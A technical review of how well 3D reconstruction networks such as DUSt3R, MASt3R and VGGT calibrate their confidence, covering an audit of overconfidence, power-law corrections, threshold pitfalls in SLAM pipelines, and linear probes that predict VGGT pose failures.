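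For a single pixel with error $e$, the loss is smallest where its derivative, $e - \alpha/C$, is zero, which gives $C = \alpha/e$. But the network computes confidence from image features, without access to the error, so pixels with similar features get the same confidence even when their errors differ. If $n$ pixels share the confidence $C$ and have a mean error of $\bar e$, their combined loss is $n(C\bar e - \alpha \log C)$, which is smallest at $C = \alpha/\bar e$. Turned around, this is

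$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\alpha}{C} = \bar e$$

At the optimum, $\alpha/C$ is the mean error of the training pixels with confidence $C$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a confidence of 10 would correspond to a mean error of 0.02. Deng and colleagues treat $\hat\sigma$ as the model's uncertainty estimate and ask whether it still matches the mean error on other data.

The 0.02 is a fraction of the mean distance of a point map's points from the origin, because training divides each map by that distance before computing the error. An error of 0.02 is therefore 4 cm in a small room where the mean distance is 2 m, and 40 cm on a street where it is 20 m. The stated uncertainty, $\alpha/C$, also stays below $\alpha$ however bad the estimate is, because the network computes $C$ as $1 + e^x$, which is always above 1.

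New models still use this form of loss. *DepthWorld* (2026), a model for robot manipulation, weights its errors by confidence in the same way, but first compresses distances with a logarithm and passes the difference through a robust loss function. For a model like this, $\alpha/C$ would estimate the mean of the compressed error, which would still need to be converted to centimetres.

### How far off the seven models are

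Deng and colleagues tested the released models without changing their weights. Besides DUSt3R, MASt3R and VGGT, they included MonST3R, CUT3R, St4RTrack and StreamVGGT, which apply similar networks to moving scenes or streams of images. The datasets range from indoor scans to street driving and animated film. A "setting" in the audit is one output head of one model on one dataset. The audit covers 168 settings and almost 28 billion pixels.

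The audit measures ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if stated uncertainty and error put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Within single images, the median correlation is 0.43, and 166 of the 168 settings exceed the pass mark of 0.10. The audit concludes that confidence ranks error quite well, which seems generous given that median and such a low pass mark. In half of the settings, the correlation is negative on more than 8% of the images, where a confidence filter would tend to remove the better pixels first. When all pixels of a setting are pooled, the median is 0.46 and seven settings fail. All seven pass within single images, so their confidence ranks pixels within an image but isn't comparable between images.

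Level is the mean ratio of error to stated uncertainty and should be 1. The audit sorts pixels into 14 bins by confidence and fails a bin only if the whole confidence interval for its level lies above 1.10 or below 0.90. Deng and colleagues computed those intervals by resampling whole scenes, because pixels from the same scene are not independent. For the five models trained against ground truth, 1,224 bins failed, all because the error was too large for the stated uncertainty.

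A model could be wrong by the same factor everywhere, which would be easy to fix. Slope tests for this. It is the exponent $b$ in a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes,

$$\ln \bar e = c + b \ln \hat\sigma$$

If the slope $b$ is 1, the error halves when the stated uncertainty halves. The median $b$ is 0.65, so a tenfold drop in stated uncertainty goes with only a 4.5-fold drop in error. In 123 of the 168 settings, $b$ is reliably below 1.

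The last test measures the coverage of intervals derived from the stated uncertainty. For the same five models, the intervals were too narrow at all 11 levels tested, from 10% to 99%. The medians for each model follow.

| Model | Rank correlation within images | Factor by which the level is off | Error ÷ stated uncertainty, least → most confident bin | Slope | Interval coverage at a stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
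| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.78 | 1.26 → 3.22 | 0.70 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 2.54 | 1.67 → 3.19 | 0.76 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 5.65 | 2.14 → 15.24 | 0.30 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 3.39 | 1.99 → 7.62 | 0.50 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 3.00 | 2.31 → 6.08 | 0.40 | 40% |
| StreamVGGT (against its teacher) | 0.43 | 1.11 | 1.26 → 1.01 | 1.01 | 90% |
| VGGT ($\alpha$ assumed) | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.69 → 3.67 | 0.42 | not given |

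MASt3R is the worst case, with an error about 15 times the stated uncertainty among its most confident pixels. StreamVGGT looks calibrated only because the audit scored it against the larger model whose outputs it was trained to copy. Against ground truth, its error is 2.47 and 3.35 times the stated uncertainty at the two ends of its confidence range.

VGGT's $\alpha$ is not public, so the audit used a default value. A different value would multiply every ratio in VGGT's row by the same factor. It would not change the slope or the finding that the ratio is five times higher for the most confident pixels than for the least confident. VGGT also has the weakest ranking within images of the seven models.

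One plausible reason overconfidence grows with confidence is that some errors don't depend on the individual pixel. Suppose a misjudged scene size shifts every point by 3 cm. A stated uncertainty of 10 cm is then too small by a factor of about 1.3, and one of 1 cm by a factor of about 4.

### A stop rule that never fires

A worked illustration shows what a factor of 2.4 does to a robot. Assume that errors follow an exponential distribution, which is the shape the training loss implies if you read it as a likelihood. (Dividing the loss by $\alpha$ gives $e/\hat\sigma + \log\hat\sigma$ plus a constant, the negative log-likelihood of an exponential distribution with mean $\hat\sigma$.) With a mean error of $\mu$, the chance of exceeding a tolerance $t$ is

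$$P(e > t) = e^{-t/\mu}$$

A robot has a tolerance of 5 cm and a rule to stop when the failure probability exceeds 5%. For every point on the object ahead, the model predicts an uncertainty of 1 cm after conversion to metric units. This gives a failure probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, so the robot carries on. If the mean error is really 2.4 cm, the failure probability is $e^{-5/2.4}$, or 12.5%, and the robot should have stopped.

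The rule would fire once the stated uncertainty reached 1.67 cm, when the mean error would be 4 cm and the true failure probability 29%. Under the exponential assumption, if the mean error is $k$ times the stated uncertainty, a stated failure probability of $p$ corresponds to a true probability of $p^{1/k}$, whatever the tolerance. With $k = 15$, the factor from MASt3R's most confident bin, the true probability would be 72% instead of the original 0.7%.

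A perfect ranking would not change any of this. The exact percentages, however, depend on the error distribution being exponential, and Deng and colleagues found that its shape differs between scenes.

### Training longer does not fix it

Deng and colleagues ran two experiments on DUSt3R to test whether the models had not finished learning to estimate their confidence. First, they trained a fresh confidence head on the frozen network with two of DUSt3R's own datasets. The new head was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames. Second, they resumed training the released DUSt3R on CO3Dv2, a collection of object videos from its original training data. The level started at 2.79, reached 1.10 after about 300 updates, and stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 for ten more epochs under two learning-rate schedules.

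The loss therefore does what the derivation predicts on whatever data the model is currently training on, and a longer run would give the same result. So a few hundred updates on labelled scenes from a robot's workplace might calibrate the model there, though Deng and colleagues did not try this on an entirely new kind of scene.

The optimum depends on the data, the normalisation and the target that defines the error. The audit changed each of these separately and kept the weights fixed.

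StreamVGGT is evidence that calibration depends on the target. It was nearly calibrated against its teacher, but its error against ground truth was 2.2 times its stated uncertainty. Its confidence predicts how far its output is from the teacher's, so it doesn't account for the teacher's own mistakes.

Normalisation matters because most of the models divide a predicted scene by its own size before computing the training error, so predicting a scene at twice the right size adds nothing to that error. MASt3R and CUT3R instead use the true size on datasets that have metric ground truth, so scale errors count there. On training scenes from ScanNet, a set of indoor scans, the errors in MASt3R's four most confident bins were 2.5 to 5.9 times the stated uncertainty when scale errors counted and 1.1 to 2.1 times when they did not. Normalisation accounts for 55 to 64% of the overconfidence in that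 case, but the audit could make this comparison only for MASt3R. Scale errors have to be counted when a robot arm needs metric distances.

Even within the same datasets, levels were higher on unseen scenes than on scenes the models had trained on. MonST3R's level rose from 1.38 to 2.34, and St4RTrack's rose from 0.98 to 6.05.

Other explanations did not account well for the overconfidence. Splitting the datasets into indoor and outdoor, static and moving, or real and synthetic changed its level by at most a factor of 1.6. DUSt3R was no less overconfident on computer-generated scenes, where the ground truth is exact, which suggests that ground-truth errors were not the cause. A conservative allowance for measurement noise accounted for at most 12.7% of the failing bins.

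### A repair with two constants

If the logarithm of the error follows a straight line, you can fit the line on labelled data and use it as the new uncertainty:

$$\hat\sigma' = e^{c}\,\hat\sigma^{\,b}$$

This is the power law that Deng and colleagues recommend, with one pair of constants for each model and dataset. With the constants as published, the correction multiplies the stated uncertainty by $e^{a} C^{1-b}$, so the multiplier grows with confidence whenever the slope $b$ is below 1. With MASt3R's median values ($a = 0.70$, $b = 0.38$), the multiplier is about 3 at a confidence of 2 and about 8 at a confidence of 10. For DUSt3R, it is 1.4 and 2.0 at the same confidences.

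They fitted the constants on half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half, where the median level was off by a factor of 1.11 instead of 2.41. A single multiplier per dataset does almost as well on average, at 1.14, but doesn't change the slope, so the stated uncertainty is too large for the least confident pixels and still too small for the most confident ones. Fitting a separate multiplier in each of the 14 bins corrects the slope but can swap the order of two pixels on either side of a bin boundary. The power law keeps the order, so it doesn't improve the ranking.

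A robot in a new place has no constants fitted to that place. To simulate this, Deng and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and used the median constants from the other twelve. The median case was then off by a factor of 1.35, and the repair brought the level closer to 1 in 74% of settings. MASt3R was still off by a factor of 2.22, and StreamVGGT, which had needed little repair when measured against its teacher, got slightly worse. In the stop-rule illustration, a remaining factor of 1.35 on the overconfident side would turn a stated 5% into about 11%, which is still about twice the limit but much better than 29%.

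### Why a scene needs its own labels

The repair is accurate on average across a dataset but usually not for individual scenes. With constants fitted on other scenes of the same dataset, intervals stated at 90% contained 90.5% of the true points overall. But coverage missed its target by more than five percentage points in two thirds of the held-out scenes.

A model could produce the same mix of confidences in two rooms while its errors average 1.2 times the stated uncertainty in one and 4 times in the other. A correction that depends only on confidence has to treat the rooms alike, so it will make the intervals too wide in one and too narrow in the other. Telling the rooms apart would require comparing the model's predictions with true distances in each.

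Deng and colleagues checked this by fitting one extra multiplier to each held-out scene, using that scene's own ground truth. About 87% of scenes then came within five points. The rest missed because scenes also differ in the shape of their error distribution, such as how many very large errors they contain. Even when they matched each scene's distribution exactly, only 41% of eight-frame clips and 26% of single frames came within five points, so the same problem recurs on the timescale of a robot's decisions.

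The tests also covered four published refinements of conformal prediction, each of which gives more weight to earlier frames whose mix of confidences resembles the current frame's. None raised the share of scenes within five points. Two scenes can have similar confidences but quite different errors.

The error level of a scene may still be predictable without labels. For MASt3R, dividing the stated uncertainty by the frame's predicted scale closed about half of the gap between the best ordinary correction and the scene-by-scene one, so some of the missing information is in the model's own output. Deng and colleagues do not establish whether the rest can be inferred from anything observable. A robot with a laser scanner or a marker of known size could measure a few true distances in the scene, but the audit did not test how many it would need.

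### Other ways to produce an uncertainty

The mismatch also occurs without confidence-weighted training. Marigold, which generates depth estimates by random sampling, has no confidence head, so the audit used the disagreement among ten samples to measure its uncertainty. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only 17 to 41%, so samples from one model can agree with each other even when they are all wrong.

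UniDepth v2 predicts its own error directly but overstates it. On the ten datasets with metric ground truth, the predicted error was 3 to 34 times the actual error. Under the same exponential assumption, a robot with a tolerance of 5 cm and a predicted error of 10 cm would calculate a failure probability of 61% and stop. If the actual mean error were 1 cm, the probability would be only 0.7%, and the robot would have stopped unnecessarily.

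*Trust It or Not* replaces MASt3R's confidence with the output of a new head, Trust3R, added to the frozen model. The head is "evidential", which means it outputs a distribution over possible means and spreads for each point, and values for how much evidence supports them. Training penalises high evidence where the error is large. One pass produces an explicit probability distribution for every 3D point and takes 81 milliseconds per image pair instead of 49.

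Trust3R's main gains are in ranking only. On ScanNet++, a set of indoor scans, its AURC was 25% lower than that of MASt3R's confidence, and its AUSE was 41% lower. AUSE, the area under the sparsification error, measures how much more error remains when points are discarded by stated uncertainty instead of by true error. Applied to VGGT, the same head raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.64.

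The paper's evidence on scale is a table of negative log-likelihoods, which penalise a distribution for putting little probability on the true point. Trust3R does better than a simpler Gaussian head on the two indoor datasets but worse on KITTI, a driving dataset, where it scores 9.42 against 3.51 (lower is better). Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, who built Trust3R, attribute this mainly to distant points, noting that pixels beyond 10 m account for 79.3% of the total. But those pixels also make up 77.7% of the image area scored, so they contribute barely more than their share. The paper recommends using the uncertainty as a weight, not as a guarantee of correctness.

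An independent comparison in *ReVar3R* (Mahdi, Salim and colleagues, 2026) supports the ranking gains on four of five datasets, where Trust3R had a lower pooled AUSE than MASt3R's own confidence. On the fifth, the tabletop scenes of DTU, Trust3R did worse (0.637 against 0.557).

ReVar3R itself needs no training. It runs a reconstruction model several times on slightly altered images and measures how much each point moves. However, the whole reconstruction can rotate or change size between runs. A rotation of half a degree moves a point 10 m away by 9 cm and a point 1 m away by less than 1 cm, so distant points look unreliable even if their geometry is right. Mahdi and colleagues therefore align the runs before comparing them, which lowered the average AUSE from 0.543 to 0.392 across three models and six datasets. Without using labels, the method ranked errors better than the built-in confidence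 in 11 of the 18 model-dataset pairs.

It can't detect an error that stays the same in every run. When Mahdi and colleagues used it to pick out the worst tenth of points, its failure-prediction AUROC was 0.80 on DTU and 0.53 on ETH3D, where the photographs are taken further apart and the scenes are less like the training data. They also found the same limit on scale as the audit did. A correction that converts uncertainty into error size worked within the dataset it came from but failed on others, about equally for ReVar3R and Trust3R.

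*Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* had already found overconfidence in VGGT, on DTU alone. Hillemann and colleagues counted a point as inaccurate if it was more than 1 mm off, and as uncertain if its confidence was in the lower half. The uncertain half contained 61.2% of the inaccurate points in VGGT's point maps and 53.9% of those computed from its depth maps, compared with the 50% that random flagging would have caught. Hillemann and colleagues suspect the second figure is lower because points computed from depth maps also depend on the camera pose, for which VGGT gives no confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) notes the same omission across this family of models.

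Their uncertainty measure had no scale, so it could reveal overconfidence but not how large it was. The audit was meant to measure that, but it can't do so for VGGT without the missing $\alpha$.

### Fixed thresholds in reconstruction pipelines

Several reconstruction systems discard every point whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. Deng and colleagues list DUSt3R, MonST3R, VGGT and SLAM3R among them. A fixed threshold makes sense only if the same confidence corresponds to the same error everywhere.

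In the audit, DUSt3R points with a confidence of 3 have a mean error 2.5 times larger on KITTI's streets than in ScanNet's rooms. To get the ScanNet error on KITTI, an engineer would have to raise the confidence threshold from 3 to about 8. Both errors are relative to the size of the scene, and streets are larger than rooms, so the difference in metres is even greater.

For VGGT, Hillemann and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2.0 as a starting point, arguing that lower confidences correspond to meaningless negative weights in the loss. According to the audit, however, the weight is $C$ itself, which is always positive, so it does not become negative below 2.0. The empirical argument is better. On 15 DTU scenes, the best threshold for the point maps ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 with a mean of 1.9, and thresholds between 1.2 and 5 gave similar overall quality. But these are all small scenes under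 controlled lighting, so the result is weak evidence for what would work in a warehouse.

A threshold can also be relative. *PointWorld* (2026), which predicts how scenes change under robot manipulation, uses a separately trained confidence score to clean its real-world test data, keeping only points above the 80th percentile. This method requires the score to rank points well, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated. The drawback for a robot in operation would be that a percentile threshold always keeps the same share of points, even if all of them are wrong.

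Other systems use confidence as a weight. *ScaRF-SLAM* (2026) merges matching points from different frames by a confidence-weighted average. If every uncertainty is too small by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the average, so the slope matters here but the level doesn't. MP-SfM converts confidence into a standard deviation for each pixel's depth. In a least-squares fit, a point with a tenth of another point's standard deviation gets 100 times the weight. If the slope is 0.5, its error is still about a third of the other point's, so it should get only 10 times the weight.

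Thresholds can fail in a way that rescaling would not fix. MASt3R-SLAM is a simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) system, which builds a map from video while tracking the camera's position in it. It matches pixels between two frames and computes the share of matches that have a confidence score above 1.5 and for which the network's two predictions of the point agree to within 10 cm. If the share falls below 0.333, the system adds the frame to its map. When it has lost its position, it accepts a candidate location if the share is above 0.30.

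*Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) tested this system on recordings made in near darkness. The network produced self-consistent geometry even though it could detect little of the scene, and two frames of pure noise scored as high on consistency as a real dark pair (0.936 and 0.935). In one recording of 1,605 frames, the share almost never fell below 0.333, so the system stored only 7 frames, yet it reported a normal frame rate and no errors. In another, it accepted 497 of 543 candidate locations. More than 95% of the matches it accepted in the dark contradicted the true camera positions.

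Raising the thresholds for adding a frame and accepting a location to 0.80 increased the share of recordings with a usable amount of map from one in six to five in six, but the matches were as wrong as before. Rajule and colleagues then built an alarm that goes off when consistency is suspiciously high. A limit of 0.65 caught 9 of 11 failed runs with no false alarms on the data they had used to choose it. But a healthy run from a walking four-legged robot with a different camera reached 0.72, which would trigger a false alarm.

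When the alarm went off, the software switched to network weights adapted to low light. It then stored 187 frames from the recording that had previously yielded 7, but the positions were still wrong by 1.27 m on average, in a room of about 3 by 4 m.

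## Detecting wrong camera poses that VGGT reports with confidence

The seven models in the audit output a badly scaled confidence for each point, which can be rescaled, but VGGT outputs no confidence for its camera poses. Wang and colleagues trained VGGT's depth and point maps with a confidence-weighted loss like DUSt3R's, but they trained its cameras with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This loss has no confidence weight, so training did not teach the network to estimate confidence in its poses. The successor *VGGT-Ω* uses the absolute error for its cameras, also without an uncertainty term.

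A wrong pose can do more damage than a wrong point, because an error in the relative pose of two cameras misplaces everything in the second image with respect to the first. VGGT can get the shape of both halves of a room right and still join them at the wrong angle. Its depth confidence can still be high, because each depth may be correct as seen from its own camera.

In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (October 2026), Srinivasan and Nordström test whether VGGT's internal activations contain signs of error that are missing from its outputs. Their opening example pairs an aerial photograph of a gate with a ground-level one. VGGT's confidence on this pair is higher than on 74% of the pairs in their benchmark, but the predicted cameras are off by 141 pixels.

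### Pose error in pixels

Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues built the benchmark, HardMatch, from 100 categories of Wikimedia Commons (*LoMa*, 2026). (Nordström worked on both papers.) They sampled 100 image pairs per category and kept those on which RoMa v2, a model that matches pixels between images, was uncertain. They then inspected these by hand until they had 10 matchable pairs per category. Some pairs combine a photograph with a drawing, or two photographs taken a century apart. Because they chose difficult pairs, you can't use failure rates on HardMatch to estimate how often VGGT fails on ordinary images.

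Nobody knows the true camera poses for such photographs. Nordström and colleagues instead marked between 8 and 28 matching points by hand in each pair, and epipolar geometry turns these into a test of the cameras. A pixel in the first image fixes a ray from the first camera, but not how far along the ray the surface lies. In the second image this ray appears as a line, called the epipolar line. If the cameras are right, the matching point is somewhere on that line:

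$$x_2^\top F x_1 = 0, \qquad F = K_2^{-\top}[t]_\times R\,K_1^{-1}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pixel positions with a 1 appended, $R$ and $t$ are the relative rotation and translation, $K_1$ and $K_2$ contain the focal lengths, and $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that multiplies a vector to give its cross product with $t$, in the order $t \times v$ for a vector $v$. The epipolar error is the distance in pixels between the marked point and the line.

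Srinivasan and Nordström computed $F$ from VGGT's own predicted cameras and took the median error over the marked points. They counted a pair as a failure if this median exceeded 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width. After they removed pairs with moving content or too few points, 903 pairs in 97 categories remained, and VGGT failed on 34.9% of them. The failure rate is 63.7% with a limit of 10 pixels and 25.1% with a limit of 100 pixels.

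Fifty pixels is a lenient limit for a robot. If the focal length equals the image width, a camera rotation of about 3° is enough to shift the lines that far, and a 3° error misplaces a wall 10 m away by half a metre.

The test misses errors that move a point along its own epipolar line. It also misses errors in the distance between the cameras, because doubling $t$ only doubles $F$, which leaves the epipolar lines unchanged. It can also count a wrong focal length as a pose failure even if the pose is right.

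### A linear probe on frozen features

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network's weights stay frozen. VGGT first encodes each image separately. A stack of blocks called the aggregator then alternates between attention within each image and across images, and a camera head turns the result into poses. Srinivasan and Nordström chose in advance to use the output of the last cross-image block as the main probe's input.

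For each pair they averaged the activations over each image and then over the two images. They reduced the average to 128 numbers $z$ with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Logistic regression turns these numbers into a failure score,

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}$$

with weights $w$ and $b$ fitted to pairs labelled as failures or successes. To test the probe, they divided the categories into ten groups and tested on each group after training on the other nine. No test pair therefore came from a category in the training data. Without this precaution, the probe could have learned that photographs of one particular landmark tend to fail.

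The probe predicted failures with an AUROC of 93.5%. The lower of the two images' average VGGT point-map confidences reached 79.7%. A classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs reached only 77.7%, so the outputs seem to contain little information about failure beyond the confidence.

"All outputs" is a slight overstatement. That classifier received the cameras and summary statistics of the confidences, but not the depth maps, so it couldn't check whether the depths from the two images agree. It is not known whether such a check would close much of the gap.

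The obvious artefacts don't explain the result. With shuffled labels the probe fell to 51.6%, and a probe given only the size and shape of the images scored 49.8%. Pairs with a predicted camera distance near zero make $F$ unstable, but removing them left the AUROC at 93.4%. The probe also beat confidence at every failure limit from 10 to 100 pixels.

### Failures on the most confident pairs

VGGT's confidence separates easy pairs from hard ones. Srinivasan and Nordström divided the pairs into four equal groups by confidence, and the failure rate fell from 64% in the least confident group to 6% in the most confident. Within each group, however, using confidence to predict which pairs would fail was close to guessing.

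| Confidence group | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 47% | 90% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 91% |
| Third quarter | 64% | 92% |
| Highest quarter | 57% | 82% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against confidence, because any score looks worse within a narrow band of its own values, where most of the variation that made it useful is gone. The probe's scores aren't restricted in this way. Still, a robot that already discards low-confidence pairs is left with just such a band, and the table suggests that VGGT's confidence provides little more information about the remaining pairs.

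The most confident half of the pairs gives a less noisy comparison than the top quarter because it contains about 55 failures (12.2% of its pairs) rather than about 14. In that half, the probe detects failures with an AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 69.9% for VGGT's confidence. Among the failures, the probe flagged a photograph matched to a drawing, with an error of 1,181 pixels, but missed an extreme zoom on which VGGT was more confident than on 92% of pairs.

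### What abstention would achieve

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe's abstention recall is 87.6% and its precision 78.9%. Srinivasan and Nordström set a threshold on VGGT's confidence that flags about as many pairs, which gave a recall of 68.3% and a precision of 61.4%. Converted into approximate counts, this is:

| | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 315 | 276 | 215 |
| Successes wrongly flagged, of 588 | 74 | 135 |
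| Failure rate among the remaining pairs | 7% | 18% |

Under a stricter rule that keeps only the best-scoring half of the pairs, the failure rate is 3.8% with the probe and 12.4% with confidence. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the failure rate over all shares of pairs answered, is 0.096 for the probe and 0.154 for confidence. A perfect ranking would give 0.070.

Srinivasan and Nordström weighted the two classes equally in training, although only 35% of pairs fail, so the probe's scores overstate the probability of failure. If the probe were otherwise calibrated, the threshold of 0.5 would correspond to a failure probability of about 35% on HardMatch. By the cost rule, that threshold suits a robot for which abstaining is about a third as bad as failing. Srinivasan and Nordström present the score as a ranking and don't test its calibration.

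Precision would also drop on easier images, where failures are rarer. If 2% of pairs failed, and the probe caught the same share of failures and wrongly flagged the same share of correct poses as on HardMatch, its precision would be about 12%.

A system that abstains also needs a fallback, and the probe proved redundant when that fallback was LoMa, a dedicated matcher. Srinivasan and Nordström tried routing each pair to either VGGT or LoMa. They scored both methods by the share of marked points within tolerance, averaged over tolerances up to 10 pixels. VGGT scored 19.9% and LoMa 50.8%. Routing with the probe reached 51.1%, and a router with access to the ground truth would have reached only 52.1%. A system with enough time and compute to run LoMa on such pairs should therefore run it on all of them. They also suggest falling back on another view or a slower reconstruction method, but did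 not test either with the probe on HardMatch.

### Where the signal appears in the network

Probes on the image encoder never exceed 65.2% AUROC, so neither image alone shows much of what makes a pair fail. More surprisingly, the first ten or so aggregator blocks add nothing, even though they already combine the two images. AUROC then climbs from 69% after block 11 to 81% after block 12 and 93% after block 15, and stays there through the last block.

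The same experiment on a second model, π³, gave a similar profile. Like VGGT, π³ alternates between attention within each image and attention across images, but it doesn't treat the first image as a reference. It failed on 34.6% of the pairs.

| | VGGT | π³ |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 79.7% | 62.2% |
| Classifier on all outputs | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| Probe, best of three encoder blocks | 65.0% | 66.3% |
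| Probe, last attention block | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Own confidence, most confident half | 69.9% | 52.8% |
| Probe, most confident half | 90.0% | 92.7% |

Confidence is even less useful in π³. Among the half of pairs where π³ is most confident, 27.3% fail, and confidence predicts which ones barely better than guessing. The probe's AUROC is flat through the first 21 cross-view blocks and reaches 92% by block 33. The same two researchers tested both networks with the same labels, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

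### What "the model knows" can mean

Srinivasan and Nordström conclude that VGGT knows more about its failures than it reports. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that a probe trained on labelled failures can predict new ones from VGGT's activations. They suggest that the activations retain evidence of badly aligned views and that the camera head discards it. This is plausible, but the experiments don't show whether the camera head uses that evidence. One could test this by altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the predicted pose changes.

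Srinivasan and Nordström tested a score that needs no training, which partly answers the objection that the results depend entirely on the trained probe. The score is the cosine similarity between the two images' averaged activations. In VGGT's last block, low similarity predicts failure with an AUROC of 83.7%, slightly better than VGGT's confidence. In π³ the same score never exceeds 69%, so a trained probe is needed to extract the information there.

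The probe may also be detecting something simpler than failure, such as how little the two images overlap. VGGT's activations do contain information about overlap. In *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the frozen activations to decide whether two indoor views share any visible surface. Its predicted links had an intersection over union of 0.85 with the true links at the best threshold, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier method trained for the task. They propose using the network's output to audit reconstructions.

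To test whether the HardMatch probe detects failure or just low overlap, Srinivasan and Nordström applied it, without retraining, to 1,262 pairs of landmark photographs from PhotoTourism, which has true poses. For detecting rotation errors above 15°, the probe had an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 90.6% for confidence and 89.8% for the true overlap, which a robot would not know. Among pairs with almost no overlap, where overlap can't explain much, the probe had an AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 79.2% for confidence and 75.7% for overlap. The probe therefore seems to detect more than overlap, although the pairs with almost no overlap included only 20 failures.

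Even so, the probe may respond to how hard a pair is rather than to whether VGGT got it wrong. VGGT and π³ agree on which pairs are failures 81% of the time, compared with about 55% if their failures were unrelated. Much of what causes failure therefore lies in the images. A sharper test would use the 170 or so pairs on which the models disagree, and check whether a probe on VGGT's activations predicts VGGT's failures better than it predicts π³'s. Srinivasan and Nordström don't report this test. A difficulty detector may be good enough for a robot deciding whether to abstain now, but it would cause needless abstentions after an upgrade if it kept flagging pairs that the new model gets right.

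### Where the probe stops working

The probe failed to transfer to the most common pose errors on ScanNet-1500, a benchmark of indoor image pairs. VGGT's rotations there are accurate, and 113 of the 115 pose errors above 15° are errors in the direction of the camera's movement. The direction is wrong by more than 15° in 47% of pairs taken less than 10 cm apart, but in fewer than 1% of pairs taken more than 40 cm apart. A small movement changes the image so little that its direction is hard to determine.

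On these 115 errors, the HardMatch probe had an AUROC of 44.2%, worse than guessing, while VGGT's confidence reached 63.6%. A new probe trained on other ScanNet scenes reached 91.0%. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect these errors, but the HardMatch probe combines them in the wrong way. The HardMatch probe did transfer to the 32 pairs with rotation errors above 5°, where its AUROC was 79.5%, compared with 58.7% for VGGT's confidence.

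Short baselines are common in robotics. A cart moving at 0.5 m/s and recording ten frames per second travels 5 cm between frames. A 15° error in the direction of that step shifts the estimated camera position by only 1.3 cm, which may be harmless on its own, but a system that chains many such steps could drift if the errors don't cancel.

The ScanNet result also makes the probe's need for labels a bigger problem. VGGT's confidence needs no extra labels, but the probe must be trained on image pairs with known failures, and those failures must resemble the ones it will have to detect. Someone deploying it in a warehouse would need true poses for images from that warehouse, or at least from similar places, including enough images whose poses VGGT gets wrong for the probe to learn from.

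Taking more images removes most of the failures that the probe can detect. Srinivasan and Nordström gave VGGT the same 2,304 PhotoTourism pairs in batches of different sizes. The share of pairs with rotation errors above 5° fell from 3.6% with two views at a time to 1.4% with four, 0.5% with eight and 0.3% with sixteen. For the remaining failures in the larger batches, AUROC ranged from 74% to 86% for the probe and from 82% to 93% for VGGT's confidence, but there were too few failures to tell which is better. With only two views, confidence did better at the 5° limit (91.2% against 81.5%), while the probe did better for errors above 10°.

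Better failure prediction did little to improve the final poses either. Srinivasan and Nordström built ten graphs of 16 images each, with a relative pose between every two images, and combined the poses by rotation averaging, which looks for the camera orientations that best fit all of them. The probe identified bad poses with an AUROC of 98.6%. A robust averaging method already had a mean error of 0.70°. Removing the 10% of poses with the worst probe scores lowered it to 0.66°, and removing every truly bad pose lowered it to 0.67°. Fewer than 2% of the poses were bad, and the robust method could handle them on its own.

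### Perturbing the input instead

ReVar3R, the method of Mahdi and colleagues, needs no failure labels for its basic score, which is the variation between aligned runs. Their derivation shows how much spurious variance the alignment removes. If each run rotates, rescales and shifts the whole reconstruction a little, the total variance of a point at position $x$ is approximately

$$U(x) = 3\sigma^2 + (\sigma_s^2 + 2\sigma_r^2)\,\lVert x\rVert^2 + 3\sigma_t^2$$

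where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of interest and $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the variances of the scale, rotation and shift. The middle term is what makes distant points look unreliable. In a simulation with known uncertainties, the rank correlation between the unaligned variance and the truth fell from 0.99 to 0.40 as this effect grew. With alignment it stayed at 0.99.

Camera positions lie in the same coordinate frame as the points, so Mahdi and colleagues applied the same correction to them. They ran VGGT five times with altered colours and brightness, aligned the runs, and compared how much each camera's estimated position moved between runs with its position error. The rank correlation was 0.39 on DTU, but −0.30 on the indoor recordings of 7-Scenes and −0.23 on ETH3D. The negative correlations mean that cameras whose estimated positions moved less tended to have larger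 errors, so Mahdi and colleagues propose no pose-uncertainty method. The full ReVar3R method also takes about ten times as long as a single-pass uncertainty head.

VGGT treats the first image as the reference, so reordering the images can change its output even though the scene is the same. *GeoCond* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the predicted direction between two cameras varied over six orderings. On outdoor scenes with extreme changes of viewpoint, this variation ranked pose errors with an AUSE of 0.16, compared with 0.32 for VGGT's confidence (lower is better). The method can't work for π³, whose output doesn't depend on image order.

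### A rival with seven inputs

GeoCond avoids the repeated runs by training a small network to predict the variation from one pass. Its main inputs are seven numbers for each pair. Four describe the predicted geometry, including the overlap and the angle between the two lines of sight. Two measure how much VGGT's camera head revised its rotation and translation estimates, and the last is VGGT's confidence.

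After calibration on held-out data, GeoCond predicted gross pose failures with an AUROC of 85% on familiar kinds of scenes and 80% on the outdoor ones, where VGGT's confidence scored 66%. These figures aren't comparable with the probe's 93.5%, since the images and the definition of failure differ. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

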